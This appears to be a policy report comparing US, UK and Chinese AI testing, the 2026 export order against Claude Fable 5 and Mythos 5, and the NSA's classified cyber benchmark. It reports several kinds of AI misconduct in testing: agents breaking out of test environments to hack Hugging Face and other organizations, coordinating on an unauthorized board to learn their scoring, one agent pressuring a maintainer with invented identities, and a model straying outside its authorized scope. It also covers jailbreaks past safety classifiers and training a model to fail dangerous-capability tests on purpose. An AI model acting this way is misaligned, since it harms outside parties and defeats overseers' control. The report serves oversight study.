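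AISI continued to work on models that escape human control after its change of name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presented two years of test results to the public. One set of tests covered tasks involved in self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers), such as obtaining computing power. By 2025 the best models succeeded at more than 60% of these tasks, up from about 5% two years earlier. The institute thought they were still unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously.

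UK AISI's cyber tests use short tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure particular skills. They also use "cyber ranges", simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, to measure whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In 2026 UK AISI published results for two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hospitals and banks can use such results to judge how soon ordinary criminals will have similar tools.

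The tests themselves can be dangerous. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. Daghlian's and Slotin's experiments at Los Alamos had already shown that measuring a danger can cause an accident. AISI did publish an incident report, which other testers can use to check their own precautions.

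### When testing changed a model

Government tests have led developers to improve their products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer session and impersonated the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

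AISI tested the safeguards meant to keep OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of ways around them. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests.

Anthropic gave a similar account the same month, saying that government testers had found a general method of disguising harmful conversations so that its filters missed them. The company redesigned the safeguard to resist the whole class of attack rather than block only that method.

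These are good results, and they came partly from the deep access the companies gave the testers. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves and could choose which cases to publicize. All the changes were to defences against outsiders. None of the accounts describes a developer retraining a model because it misbehaved on its own, or stopping a release because of a failed test.

By 2026 Britain's AISI seemed to be contributing more than its American counterpart, CAISI. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, perhaps in classified form.

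### China's single word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. The main body that writes standards for AI *anquan* is TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity. It formally belongs to the national standards administration, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) directs its work. The CAC regulates and censors the internet, and is also an office of the Communist Party. Companies and ministries, including the police ministry, also take part in TC260's work.

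TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework divides risks into those that come from the technology itself, such as biased models, poisoned training data and hidden back doors, and those that come from its use, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, propaganda and discrimination. The first version already raised the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version made preventing loss of control one of its principles and added a method for grading risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of application.

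On paper, this is broader than anything CAISI has to test, but the framework is advisory. It sets no limit that a model must meet and no penalty for ignoring it.

TC260's standard for chatbots, which first appeared in February 2024 and became a national standard in 2025, is much more specific. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "core socialist values", includes calls to overthrow the state or split the country, as well as terrorism and obscenity. The other four cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

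To check a chatbot against this list, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some on sensitive subjects such as China's political system. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

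The standard is formally voluntary, but the CAC's local offices use such requirements when they decide whether to register a chatbot, and they also test the model themselves by asking it questions. A company cannot legally offer an unregistered chatbot to the Chinese public. China therefore has a threshold, a check and a consequence, the three parts of a safety standard that American and British testing lacks. However, a limit that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 is loose by the standards of nuclear weapons, and the tests cover what a chatbot says to users, not what an agent does.

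The 2024 version mentioned more extreme dangers but included no test for any of them. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that might help create malicious software or biological or chemical weapons. So the Chinese state enforces rules on political speech and more ordinary harms, but mostly offers recommendations on loss of control.

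American testing also has a political side. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. An answer about Taiwan that helps a chatbot pass China's tests could therefore count against it in CAISI's.

### Narrower tests or wider access?

| | United States | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
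| Who sets the threshold? | CAISI sets none; the NSA decides which models pass the cyber threshold | AISI sets none; developers set their own | TC260, under the internet regulator |
| What do the testers test? | Mainly hacking, biology, chemistry and Chinese models | Similar dangers, plus loss of control | Mainly the content of a chatbot's answers |
| Who checks the tester? | Congress, with little information since June 2026 | Ministers, Parliament and outside readers of its research | No independent body |
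| What follows from failure? | The developer decides | The developer decides | The regulator can refuse registration |
| Who can see the result? | Mostly agencies and the developer | The public sees a good deal | The public sees the standard but few results |

The number of developers giving the US institute access grew from two to five after it dropped "safety" from its name. But the first two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed with the old Safety Institute under Biden, when the TRAINS Taskforce also began. Alarm about Mythos probably did more than the new name to bring in the other three. The security agencies' contribution is easier to see in the classified tests, which need the agencies' staff and secret information.

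The United States and Britain both narrowed their institutes' work when they began describing it as security work. Britain said it would stop focusing on bias, and Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks left out the evasion of human control, which Biden's order had included. The narrowing was not permanent, but a tester that waits until a risk is demonstrable will usually be late. The October 2026 guidance deals with agents that exceed their instructions, and it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

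AISI took on the new mission in February 2025 and CAISI did so in June. AISI kept its research on loss of control and continued to publish, while CAISI came to say much less in public. CAISI stopped publishing its reports a year after its name changed, when the White House moved the lead on cyber testing to the NSA. Both institutes changed their names, so the name change cannot explain the difference. AISI had more money, steadier political support and a more established place in government.

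## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but its parent, the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. On 12 June 2026 the department issued an export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline for all customers worldwide, and the order stayed in force until 30 June.

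### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organizations for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

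Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way past some of those safeguards, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos largely because of the danger of cyberattacks on the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking skills of other companies' models. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and had put in at least $13 billion.

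The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's employees, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

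### What counts as an export

Export controls normally govern goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now need a licence. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

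The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and the rule is why Lutnick's letter could cover Anthropic's staff.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model. A rule from January 2025 had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In any case, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and Fable's users receive only its answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that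 using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans.

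Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away some of its technology. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

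Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, it dropped the case after access returned. The court therefore never decided whether Commerce had this power.

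### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Another official said that officials had begged the company for hours.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It also thought the finding was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

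Anthropic had an interest in this result, but at least one outside expert agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with what the report contained. She said the model had done what defenders need it to do.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous skill justifies controls, however common it is. Restricting a common skill harms American companies a lot and denies adversaries little. But a government cannot take a skill back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that the skill is new may mean acting too late.

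The administration mixed the two. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, which is an argument about incremental risk. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave access only to skills that other models already offered.

Officials could have made the stronger argument that, since Amazon found this jailbreak within about two days of the launch, someone might soon find a worse one. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks, but it expected someone eventually would. A short pause while experts examined the safeguards would have been reasonable, but the evidence for a worldwide shutdown with 90 minutes' notice was much weaker.

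The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the NSA had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company on the list had ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also described a fear that China would copy the model by distillation. Anthropic said nobody had raised Chinese access with it, though a source close to the company said Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request some weeks earlier.

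Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders could not tell which motive mattered most.

The shutdown also took the models away from people using them to repair software. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the order hurt defenders and angered Europeans. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, called the shutdown reckless and said it had not improved safety.

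Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The fix and the settlement

An important part of Fable's protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately makes them strict enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous requests the classifiers are meant to stop.

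Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier interrupts ordinary programming more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The 99% figure describes one known technique, so it says nothing about how Fable would resist a new one. An attacker can also try more than once. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

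1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for misuse. Anthropic also says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Outsiders mostly have to trust the company on this, because CAISI's public reports on models were on hold.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned on 1 July.

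Anthropic made four commitments to the government, which built partly on work it was already doing:

- Officials would get earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and could test their safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
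- It would help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The scale would have been useful in June, when the two sides were arguing mostly about the first criterion. But the draft sets no score at which a developer must withdraw a model.

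### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the order took effect. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to initially release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

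In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in two web browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. The company agreed to the limits and began a restricted preview on 26 June. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

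CAISI then did more testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing and was signed ten days before the action against Anthropic.

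Lutnick had used very different language a week earlier, when he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire. OpenAI could legally refuse the request, but it had just seen the consequences for a competitor that refused one.

### A consequence without a threshold

The Commerce Department acted much faster than the air force had over the SRAM-A missile. It forced Fable off the market a day after Jassy's call and got an improved safeguard in less than three weeks.

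The order did not explain how a developer could comply with it. An official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration, but did not say how to measure that level. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. They then accepted a classifier that blocks one technique most of the time.

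| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the threshold? | Commerce and the White House, without publishing one | The White House, without publishing one |
| What did the testers test? | Safeguards against misuse for hacking | Not published, though the concern was hacking |
| Who checked the tester? | Congress asked questions, and a lawsuit ended without a ruling | No known outside body |
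| What followed from failure? | A licence requirement backed by criminal penalties | A delay that OpenAI accepted |
| Who can see the result? | Officials and Anthropic, which published a summary | Officials and OpenAI |

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had required, whether it had judged other models in the same way, what would persuade it to lift the order, and whether other developers had received similar notices (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and publish them in a holding category of the export control list, which would have given every company the same threshold.

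Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported him as saying that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. When asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, though Transformer reported that CAISI played only a marginal part in the decision. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think that more regulation meant more security. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

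The order probably made Anthropic fix this jailbreak sooner, since the company considered it minor. But in 2025, government testers had obtained comparable fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI by reporting flaws privately, without cutting off anyone's access to a model. An emergency power is easier to justify when a developer refuses to fix a serious flaw, and the public evidence does not show that Anthropic did so.

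The dispute was also entirely about misuse, and the order dealt only with cybersecurity. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory independent testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

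## The NSA's classified benchmark for frontier models

The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 carried a severe penalty but had no published threshold. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June 2026, creates a secret threshold and attaches no penalty to it.

### The text of the order

Much of the order is about defending computer networks. The White House gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems against attack. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The rules on frontier models are all in Section 3, which takes up less than two pages.

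Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The agencies also had to decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn how its model did.

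The director of the NSA makes the final determination, but must first consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is slightly unclear from the order's wording whether the director determines where the threshold lies or whether a particular model has reached it, but reporters and critics have generally taken it to mean both. The order requires the agencies to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, on the programme as a whole, but does not require the director to consult it on the threshold.

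Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as hospitals, banks and utilities that would use it to find their own weaknesses. The government and the developer choose these partners together. News reports often wrongly describe the access period as the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January at the earliest, 61 days before the public release.

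Section 3 ends with the clause against mandatory licensing, so designation does not require a developer to do anything, including adding safeguards, waiting for a result or acting on what the testers find.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft set a 90-day window. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

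Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who would run the tests. The final order largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour.

It is hard to know how much the lost 60 days matter for finding flaws, since thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch missed the jailbreak that Amazon found. The shorter window matters more for fixing flaws. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to settle the Fable dispute, so if testers found a similar flaw after the twelfth day of a 30-day window, the developer would probably have to postpone the release or release the model with the flaw unfixed. Sacks praised the 30-day window because it would not delay releases, but testing that cannot delay a release leaves little room to uncover a serious problem.

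### A finished framework that nobody published

On 3 August the White House said the framework had met its deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day, the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). At a conference that day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. He also argued that traditional regulations would be out of date within 48 hours.

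The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. Early testing matters more for open models because nobody can recall their weights after release, when a test can only warn people about the danger. The administration might still reply that open models usually trail the best closed ones, and that officials can test them after release like anyone else.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. Protect Democracy, another non-profit, sued four agencies to obtain it, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued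 amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson replied that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He wrote that it was not known which models the framework covers, who has been given the text, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

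### Who takes part?

Very few of the developers involved have been publicly named. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, and called the process "productive". In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to frontier developers but did not name them. "We want access to all the models," he said at a public event, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Access could mean using a finished model through a company's servers, running a copy on government computers or testing a model before release. Kosiba's remarks did not show that any developer had yet handed over a model under the new programme.

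The programme may already affect Britain's AISI. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the National Cyber Director's office had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic also did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, but AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch.

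If the Politico report is accurate, Conner's description of the programme is roughly correct, because since June companies have had good reason to comply with White House requests.

### The NSA as tester and customer

The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency is experimenting with a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and see how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 while the Commerce Department's order was in force.

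This resembles the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator, but it probably biases the threshold in the other direction. The AEC had a motive to find reactors safe, whereas the NSA has a motive to set its threshold low, because each new covered model gives it grounds to ask for early access. A low threshold might be good for safety, since more models would be tested. The conflict is more worrying after the test, because an agency that has found a model excellent at breaking into foreign networks may not want the developer to weaken that skill. The NSA also helps to run the clearinghouse for software flaws, and its hackers might prefer some of those flaws to stay unpatched.

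### Criticisms and proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, who get a powerful model before their competitors do. A company that officials turn down therefore cannot tell what it lacked.

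Liu proposes two changes. First, the Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These non-profit bodies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

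The assessors would be independent of the companies but less so of the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which sponsors several of these centres. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better model of independence because it is separate from the department it examines, but the centres could start much sooner than a new board, which would need an act of Congress.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected from the opposite side. Developers can refuse to hand over a model, he wrote, but "You can't decline the label." The NSA can presumably test a released model without its developer's help, and the developer can't see or contest the test. The label carries no legal duties, so the burden is fairly small for now, but it would become serious if Congress or the Commerce Department later tied restrictions to the same secret list.

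The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the programme could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for hackers. It also finds that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

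It leaves Congress with a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests of some models before release. It also suggests considering how the action against Anthropic will affect companies' willingness to cooperate. Companies might submit models early to avoid a sudden shutdown, or they might hesitate to show officials a flaw that could provoke one.

### The case for secrecy

The government has some good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A detailed list of hacking tasks, with notes on how models solved them, would help attackers learn which methods work. Some of the tasks may also draw on weaknesses in real networks.

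Published tests also stop measuring what they are meant to. When Scale AI released its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, the company's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the specific questions rather than the skill being tested. Scale therefore withheld the data from the models it tested.

A developer might also be tempted to train a model to score low on a test of dangerous skills. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model can do 60 of them. If its developer knew 80 of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the model would solve about 12 of the other 20. Its score would drop from 60% to about 12%, but it would still be able to do nearly everything else it could do before.

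These arguments justify hiding only the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, because a developer could aim just below a published line. Scale published DualChem's size, subjects and overall results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST started a programme in July that tests models on data it keeps private. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of skill it tests, how it protects the models it holds and how a developer can challenge a mistake. The administration's classification of the framework document supports this, since officials evidently decided it contains no national secrets.

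### When the agents left the test

The benchmark's most important limitation is that it measures only how well a model can hack. The alarm in the summer of 2026 was about models choosing to hack targets that nobody had told them to hack.

In July, OpenAI was using an environment that was supposed to be isolated to test how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, and had loosened their cybersecurity safeguards for the test. The agents got out and broke into some of the systems that run Hugging Face's platform. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

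Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta's models had also hacked real systems, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

Britain's AISI had a similar failure during its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions on the live internet, Nextgov/FCW reported. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, then invented online identities to pressure the human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

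Several of these incidents happened during the kind of test the executive order calls for. The NSA's programme therefore needs very strong barriers around its tests, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has them.

### Would the benchmark have caught GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

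A score for hacking skill could not have revealed this by itself. The expected number of break-ins over *N* tasks is

*N* × *p* × *q*,

where *p* is the chance that the model attempts an unauthorized attack during a task and *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A test of cyber capability measures only *q*. Suppose model A succeeds in 60% of its attacks but attempts one on its own initiative in only one task in 1,000. Model B succeeds in 30% but attempts one in every 20 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks the results are:

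- model A: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 6 break-ins
- model B: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 150 break-ins

If the threshold were a success rate of 50%, the NSA would designate model A but not model B, which is 25 times as dangerous in this respect.

AISI has measured something closer to the product of *p* and *q*. In a simulation with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Part of the difference may come from Astra's greater skill, because the test counts only completed attacks. But the test at least gives models a chance to misbehave unasked, and AISI made the result public. If American officials are now withholding models from AISI, the public could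 lose an unusually useful measure of how models behave.

A capability test is a sensible way to choose which models need closer attention, because a model with no hacking skill cannot break into anything, however badly it behaves. GPT-6.1 Astra would very probably have qualified. Government testers with early access could then have noticed the bad behaviour that OpenAI saw, but only if they looked for it. By all public accounts, the tests measure offensive skill. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as assessments of what frontier models could do in a cyberattack.

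The NSA addresses conduct in other work. Under the ten voluntary practices it published with NIST and CISA in October, developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their containment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several of the practices. Developers should place decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes where it should not, have outside auditors assess their controls, and start or resume a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk. They should also report control incidents and near misses to the renamed CAISI and the NSA. So the agencies have a workable definition of bad conduct, but the executive order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities. Adding conduct would probably require a new order or a very broad reading of this one.

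### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

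The accord deals with conduct much more directly than the executive order does. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would explain by the end of the month how they planned to monitor their models' alignment. One aim is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what went wrong at Hugging Face.

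The companies also agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The sequence is odd because the auditors will start up to a month before there is a standard to audit against. Each company will also write its own standard and hire its own auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a client.

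| | NSA benchmark | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the threshold? | The NSA's director | Each company, for itself |
| What do the testers test? | Hacking skill | Internal controls, including those on a model's conduct |
| Who checks the tester? | No outside body with the necessary access | A committee of the company's own board |
| What follows from failure? | A request for early access, which the developer can decline | Nothing in law |
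| Who can see the result? | Officials, and the developer "as appropriate" | The company, its auditor and its board |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that such an arrangement can work. The company gave up a major release because its own tests found a failure of conduct. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and a developer under less pressure might have interpreted the same results more leniently.

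### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, so the deadline would be about the beginning of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

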